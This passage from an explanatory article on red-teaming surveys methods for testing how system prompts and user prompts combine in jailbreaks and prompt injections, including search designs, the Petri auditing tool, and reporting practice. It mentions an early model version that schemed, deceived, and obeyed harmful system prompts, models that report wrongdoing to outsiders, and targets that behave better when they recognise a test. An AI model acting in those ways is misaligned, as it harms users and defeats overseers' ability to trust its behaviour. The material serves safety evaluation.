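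A fixed set of attacks can also make a defence look stronger than it would be against an attacker who expects it. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) tested prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material a model reads, on models that put a logic solver's verified result into words. A protective system prompt telling the model to trust the verified result and distrust the accompanying notes cut successful attacks from 295 to 68 over two runs.

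The researchers then wrote two new attacks to get around the protective prompt. Against the same prompt, the original attacks succeeded 14% of the time, while the new ones succeeded 22% and 43% of the time. The prompt's protection therefore depended on whether the attacker had planned for it. The effect also differed between models.

More specific warnings don't necessarily solve the problem. *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents* (2026) tested command-line agents with a system prompt that named the exact attack they were about to face. Even with this warning, which a real defender could rarely provide, 23.0% of the attacks succeeded. A separate guardian system lowered the rate to 12.9% without changing the agent's model.

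*The Model Knows Better* (2026) studied medical systems made of several AI agents. Strengthening the system prompt changed the share of harmful answers by at most 5 percentage points, and in some setups raised it. A defence that checked medical interpretations against the patient's observations lowered the share from 27–34% to 12–20%. These studies concern planted instructions, not jailbreaks by users, so their rates are weak evidence of how often a safety prompt would stop a harmful request.

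xAI reports in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) that adding a refusal policy and a warning about jailbreaks to the system prompt greatly reduced harmful answers. With these safeguards, Grok 4 answered at most 1% of harmful requests, whether the jailbreak was in the user message or the system message. The card doesn't give rates without the safeguards, so readers can't calculate how much the prompt helped.

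For the later Grok 4.20, xAI (2026) credits safety training and reports rates of 1% to 2% for user jailbreaks and 0% for system jailbreaks. These rates cover only the jailbreaks that xAI chose, and some of Timm and colleagues' combined attacks still worked on the newer Grok 4.5. Neither card reports a test that put adversarial text in the system and user messages at the same time.

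## Testing both layers together

A joint test can't cover every possible pair of prompts, because developers and users can write any number of them, so the tester has to choose which pairs to run. The usual ways of choosing find different things:

| Design | What goes in | What comes out | Cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid | A list of system prompts and a list of user prompts | A success rate for every pair | The lengths of the lists multiplied together | Prompts missing from the lists |
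| Random sample of deployments | System prompts from real applications | The average risk across applications | Rises with the precision needed | Rare applications that are easy to attack |
| Selected combinations | Features of prompts, such as a persona or an encoding | At least one test of every two features together | A few combinations | Effects that need three features |
| Adaptive search | A starting point and a score to maximise | Examples of harmful pairs | Depends on when the search stops | Pairs the search never reaches, and how common failures are |

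### Grids, samples and selected combinations

*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) describes a full grid on Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, in which each of 100 system prompts was paired with each of 2,622 attack prompts, for 262,200 pairs. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the system prompts, which were of six kinds, including safety rules, personas and output formats. If both lists in a grid include a baseline, a tester can calculate every interaction between them, but the results cover only the prompts on those lists. Because a model wrote these system prompts, the grid can show how much system prompts matter for Gemma but not how many real applications are vulnerable.

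A company that serves thousands of developers can test system prompts drawn at random from its own traffic. It has to decide whether to give each application or each message the same chance of selection, since a few popular applications may produce most of the messages. Either way, a random sample gives a fair estimate of an average but is likely to miss rare cases. If 1% of applications are vulnerable, a random sample of 50 applications has a 61% chance of including none of them (0.99^50).

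Software testers often check only selected combinations of settings. A program with ten on-off settings has 1,024 configurations, but testing six of them is enough to cover every combination of any two settings. In one test, all ten settings are off. Each setting is on in three of the other five tests, and no two settings have the same three. Any two groups of three out of five overlap, so any two settings are on together at least once. The groups also differ, so each of the two settings is on at least once while the other is off.

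The ten settings could be five features of the system prompt, such as a persona or a ban on warnings, and five features of the user prompt, such as flattery or an encoding. The reduction in test runs depends on splitting prompts into features this way. If each prompt is a single unit, covering every pair of system and user prompts means running the full grid.

Six tests are also too few to measure any effect reliably. Six features are on in each of the last five tests, so a safety reminder could hide the effect of a harmful combination, and a harmful reply would have many possible causes. The tester would have to follow up any failure with a two-by-two test or a full factorial regression. Covering every combination of three settings takes 12 tests instead of six. The approach seems untried on pairs of system and user prompts, so it's unclear how many real failures it would find.

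### What a smaller test can miss

Suppose a test grid has 50 system prompts and 500 requests, made up of 50 harmful requests that each appear in plain words and in nine jailbreak versions. This grid contains the four cells for every two-by-two test of a system prompt and a jailbreak. With five replies to each pair, it needs 50 × 500 × 5 = 125,000 replies, and each reply needs a verdict. At one minute per verdict, a person would need about 2,080 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work, so an automated judge has to do most of the judging.

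Repeating each attack matters because, after a single reply, an attack that works one time in five can look the same as one that always works. In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) repeated each attack several times with different random seeds. They call the average success of an individual attack its "discoverability".

A tester can save replies by running a cheap first stage on many pairs and a second stage on the suspicious ones. These two screens cost the same:

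| First stage | Second stage | Total replies |
|---|---|---|
| One reply to each of the 25,000 pairs | Four more replies for 2,500 pairs that gave a harmful one | 35,000 |
| Five replies for each system prompt with 50 random requests | Five replies for the ten worst system prompts with the other 450 requests | 35,000 |

Each needs 72% fewer replies than the full grid, but they miss different interactions. If a pair fails 20% of the time, a tester who collects one reply per pair will miss the failure in four cases out of five, compared with one in three for the full grid. An interaction that affects most requests would still show up, because each combination of a system prompt and a jailbreak has 50 replies, one for each request.

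The screen that samples requests is better at measuring the pairs it tries, but its main drawback is that it can miss harm that only a few requests trigger. If a system prompt causes harm with only five of the 500 requests, a random sample of 50 misses all five 59% of the time. Even if the sample includes one, the system prompt may look safe on average and not reach the second stage.

Screening each layer separately requires even fewer tests. Testing all the system prompts with plain requests, and all the requests with the baseline system prompt, takes 2,950 pairs. The tester could then combine only the parts that looked dangerous, but this would miss the interactions that joint tests are meant to find. For example, the persona that strengthened PAP on GPT-4o-mini would probably have looked harmless and been left out.

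Ranking system prompts by how much they reduce refusals would have kept that persona on GPT-4o-mini, but it reduced refusals much less on Llama-3.1-8B. The first stage should therefore include a few of the strongest known jailbreaks alongside the plain requests.

The second stage also needs fresh replies. Suppose a pair produces harmful replies 20% of the time and reaches the second stage because its first reply was harmful. If the tester counts that reply together with four new ones, the expected rate is (1 + 4 × 0.2) / 5 = 36%, nearly twice the true figure. Using only the four new replies removes this bias.

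### A dataset with both prompts

Testers who need prompts for a grid can start with JailbreakDB, a public dataset from *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025). It has 445,752 jailbreak entries from 48 sources and 1,094,122 harmless entries from 14 sources. The system prompt and the user prompt are in separate columns, and the other three columns give the source, whether the entry is a jailbreak attempt, and whether it uses a technique such as role-play or encoding.

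The paper calls the entries system-user prompt pairs but doesn't report how many have text in the system prompt column or whether any system prompt appears with several user prompts. Both are easy to check in the data, and they determine how useful the collection is for joint testing. If the system prompts don't share any user prompts, the entries are separate examples rather than a grid of combinations.

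An empty system prompt can also mean either that the original researchers used none or that the text was lost. Hong and colleagues note that five entries from an old automated attack come from runs marked as missing a system prompt.

The dataset records jailbreak attempts but not whether they worked, so it can't provide success rates. A tester could pair system prompts from one column with user prompts from the other and run each combination on a current model. Two sources account for 58% of the jailbreak entries, so a simple random sample would mostly reflect those two. Hong and colleagues recommend sampling evenly across sources and applying every attack to the same set of plain requests. A joint test should likewise include each request in all four cells.

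### Searching for harmful pairs

An adaptive search uses the results so far to decide what to try next. Most published searches change one prompt. In *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* (2026), a program proposes a system prompt, a judge gives the replies a danger score from 0 to 1, and the program uses the score in its next proposal. The harmful user queries stay fixed. The aim is the system prompt with the highest average score over all the queries:

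s* = the system prompt s that maximises the average of J(x, M(s, x))

Here x is a user query, M(s, x) is the model's reply and J is the judge's score. Because the search maximises an average, it will select a system prompt that causes moderate harm with every query over one that causes great harm with a few.

*REPRO* (2026) reverses this arrangement by searching over user prompts and checking them under several system prompts. The search aims for a high success rate, a high "transfer rate" across the system prompts, few signs that a filter could detect, and a short prompt. This tests both layers, but the transfer aim favours attacks that work across system prompts. Suppose one attack always works under one of ten system prompts and never under the others, while another works 30% of the time under all ten. Their average success rates are 10% and 30%, so the attack that depends on a particular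 system prompt ranks lower. A search for cross-layer attacks would have to reward the best pair of system and user prompts, or the size of the interaction between them, instead of the average.

Very few methods seem to search for the system prompt and user prompt together. The persona study is among the closest, but its program searched for a persona first, and the researchers then combined it with existing user-side attacks. Nearly all of these pairs beat either part alone. Searching for both prompts together might have found stronger pairs, or it might have used more queries to find the same ones.

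Speech models offer an analogy, with text and audio in place of the system prompt and user prompt. *On Optimizing Multimodal Jailbreaks for Spoken Language Models* (Krishnan, Stańczak and Klakow, 2026) compared attacks on the text, on the audio and on both, using four open models. The joint attack succeeded 1.5 to 20 times as often as attacks on one input. A joint attack that succeeds more than twice as often as the stronger single attack must exceed the additive prediction, so the largest multiples are a sign of a positive interaction, though a multiple of 1.5 is not necessarily one.

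The same study tested a staged search, which first settled the text without any audio, then kept it fixed while changing the audio. This took a quarter to a sixth of the computing time. Its success rate was about 10% lower on average, and the gap was smaller when the text part was longer. For system and user prompts, the time saved by a staged search might likewise justify a lower success rate if at least one of the prompts has some effect alone. If neither does, the search could fail because the first stage would have nothing to guide it. The experiment required access to the models' internal calculations, which outside testers of commercial models don't have.

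Another analogy comes from groups of software agents that learn to cooperate by trial and error. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) studies attackers who alter what some of the agents observe. It defines interaction as we do for prompts, as the difference between the combined effect and the additive prediction. It proves that the best joint attack does at least as much harm as the separately chosen attacks do when combined (the additive prediction plus their interaction), because a joint search could always choose those same attacks. For prompts, this means that a complete search over pairs will find one at least as harmful as the most harmful system prompt combined with the most harmful user prompt. A real search may stop too early to reach that result.

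The results of a search also depend on which model writes the attacks. Hong and colleagues ran one attack on Qwen3-8B with each of four models as the attack writer, and its success rate ranged from 27% to 61%. The four models succeeded on different requests, so trying all of them would have raised the rate to 88%. A search that finds no harmful pair is therefore weak evidence that none exists, especially if it used only one attack writer.

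### Agents that write both prompts

Some developers already use a flexible form of joint search to look for many kinds of misbehaviour. In Anthropic's open-source tool *Petri* (2025), one language model, the auditor, tests another, the target. A person gives the auditor a "seed", a short description of what to test. The auditor can set the system message, send user messages, simulate tool results and roll the conversation back to try something else. A third model, the judge, scores the transcript.

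In one of the published seeds, the auditor sets up a fiction-writing assistant and tries to get it to produce a practical murder plan. Here the system prompt and the user's request both encourage compliance, a case that conflict benchmarks mostly leave out.

For the original release, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models. Five models took turns as the auditor, which gave 555 transcripts for each target, and the same five models judged every transcript. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current version has more than 170 seeds and allows up to 30 turns for each. A full run typically takes a few hours and covers far fewer pairs than the grid of 125,000 replies, but it can follow a conversation as it develops.

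Petri doesn't measure how the system prompt and user prompt interact, because its auditor can change both prompts and the tools all at once. A transcript of bad behaviour therefore doesn't show which change mattered. Petri's creators describe it as a way to explore behaviour quickly, not primarily as a benchmark. In their study of whistleblowing, they read transcripts in which models reported wrongdoing to outsiders, picked out four factors that might explain it, and tested those factors in controlled experiments. For example, models reported wrongdoing much more often in an autonomous role than in an assistant's role.

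The same method would work for a jailbreak. Once an auditor finds a harmful pair of system and user prompts, the tester can freeze both, since the auditor otherwise adapts to the target, and run the four cells with fresh replies. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) switched off Petri's rollbacks to simplify measurement, so each audit followed a single path.

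Results also depend on the auditor. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that an auditor's findings can change with the context it receives. In Anthropic's first tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook itself for the target in about 10% of its transcripts. When auditors wrote messages that were supposed to come from people, the word "curious" was 233 times as common as in real chats. A target that recognises a test from wording like this may behave better than it would in use, which would make a harmful pair of prompts look safe.

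*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes several attempts to fix this by starting from recorded sessions. One attempt replays a real session and adds a single request at the end. Anthropic started some audits of Claude Mythos 5 from selected internal coding sessions. The paper's own method lets the auditor continue for several turns, which can reveal behaviour that would not appear after a single added request.

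Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. For Petri's third version, it added Dish, which can run a test with the model's real system prompt and the software it is deployed with. This should make the test more realistic, but the system prompt stays the same throughout, so an audit with Dish can show what happens in one product. Ordinary Petri can try system prompts that nobody has deployed yet, but it may find a harmful one that no developer would write, so testers need both.

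### Harmful system prompts in developers' tests

Anthropic's experience with Claude Opus 4 shows why developers should test a model with harmful system prompts before release. Fortune (2025) reported that early versions complied with dangerous requests when given a harmful system prompt, and that Anthropic later mitigated the problem. The system card Anthropic published with the model has a section on "excessive compliance with harmful system-prompt instructions".

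Outside testers found that an early version of the model schemed and deceived at high rates, and advised against deploying it. Anthropic believed that the model's deference to harmful system prompts largely, but not entirely, explained their findings. Testers could have checked this explanation directly by varying the system prompts in those experiments.

These results make an interaction likely, but without the four cells of a two-by-two test they don't establish its size.

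The much newer system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a result in the opposite direction. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but that safety instructions in the system prompt improved how it handled them on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Developers who write their own system prompts can't assume the same improvement.

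### What to report

Published results should give the exact system prompt, even if it is only one sentence, and say so if there was none. Hong and colleagues describe each measurement by five parts: the model, the attack, the defence, the dataset and the judge. A joint test needs the system prompt as a sixth. Their software also logs the settings and the time. The date matters because a company can change a hosted model without changing the model's name.

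The report should give the four rates behind an interaction and the number of requests and replies in each cell. The interaction figure alone doesn't show whether the pair is dangerous, because +10 points could mean a rise from 0% to 10% or from 80% to 90%.

The uncertainty estimate has to account for the same requests being used in every configuration. Hong and colleagues used a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. They drew 100 requests at random, allowing repeats, and used the same draw for every configuration they compared. They did this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. This method keeps each request's results together across cells, as a two-by-two test requires. It treats the models and attacks as fixed, so a tester who wants to generalise to other system prompts has to sample system prompts as well.

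Testing a large grid of prompts produces false positives. With 50 system prompts and ten versions of each request, including the baselines, there are 49 × 9 = 441 interactions. If none were real, about 22 would appear significant at the 5% level. The tester should correct for the number of comparisons or retest the largest interactions on new requests.

Test results should include the worst pair of system prompt and attack as well as the average. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.2 gave harmful replies to 4.7% of requests on average across 16 attacks, but to 41.8% under the most successful one. Averages can also hide opposite effects. In the same experiments, the protective text RPO slightly raised the average attack success rate on five open models, but lowered the rate by 36.2 percentage points for two attacks and raised it by 14.6 to 25.5 points for four others.

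*Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) recommends reporting the minimum, mean and maximum. Its attacks combine a phrase in the user's query with a hidden template in one of several cooperating agents, and each part can look harmless alone. The template is in a compromised agent rather than a developer's system prompt, so the case is only analogous, but the average is misleading for the same reason.

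The highest success rate in a grid of system prompts and request versions usually overestimates that pair's true rate, because the tester picked it for being high. Suppose all 500 pairs had a true success rate of 10%, and the tester collected 50 independent replies for each. The highest observed rate would typically be about 24% by chance. The report should therefore give the worst pair's rate on newly collected replies, ideally to new requests.

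Test reports should specify which prompt the judge received with each reply. Hong and colleagues gave one automated judge the same saved replies twice, once with the original harmful request and once with the full jailbreak prompt. It marked 3% to 18% of the replies as harmful with the original request and 83% to 94% with the jailbreak prompt. In one example, it flagged a reply that only analysed a suspicious character described in the prompt. The researchers had no human labels to show which set of judgments was more accurate overall.

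When a test varies both prompts, the tester also has to decide whether to show the judge the system prompt. A judge that doesn't see it may miss the purpose of a reply that depends on both prompts, but one that does will read different text in each row of the two-by-two table. If a hostile persona makes the judge stricter only when it also sees a jailbreak, its verdicts will show an interaction even if the model's replies are equally harmful in all four cells. A tester can check for this by having the judge score a sample of replies from every cell with and without the prompts, then comparing both sets of verdicts with human labels.
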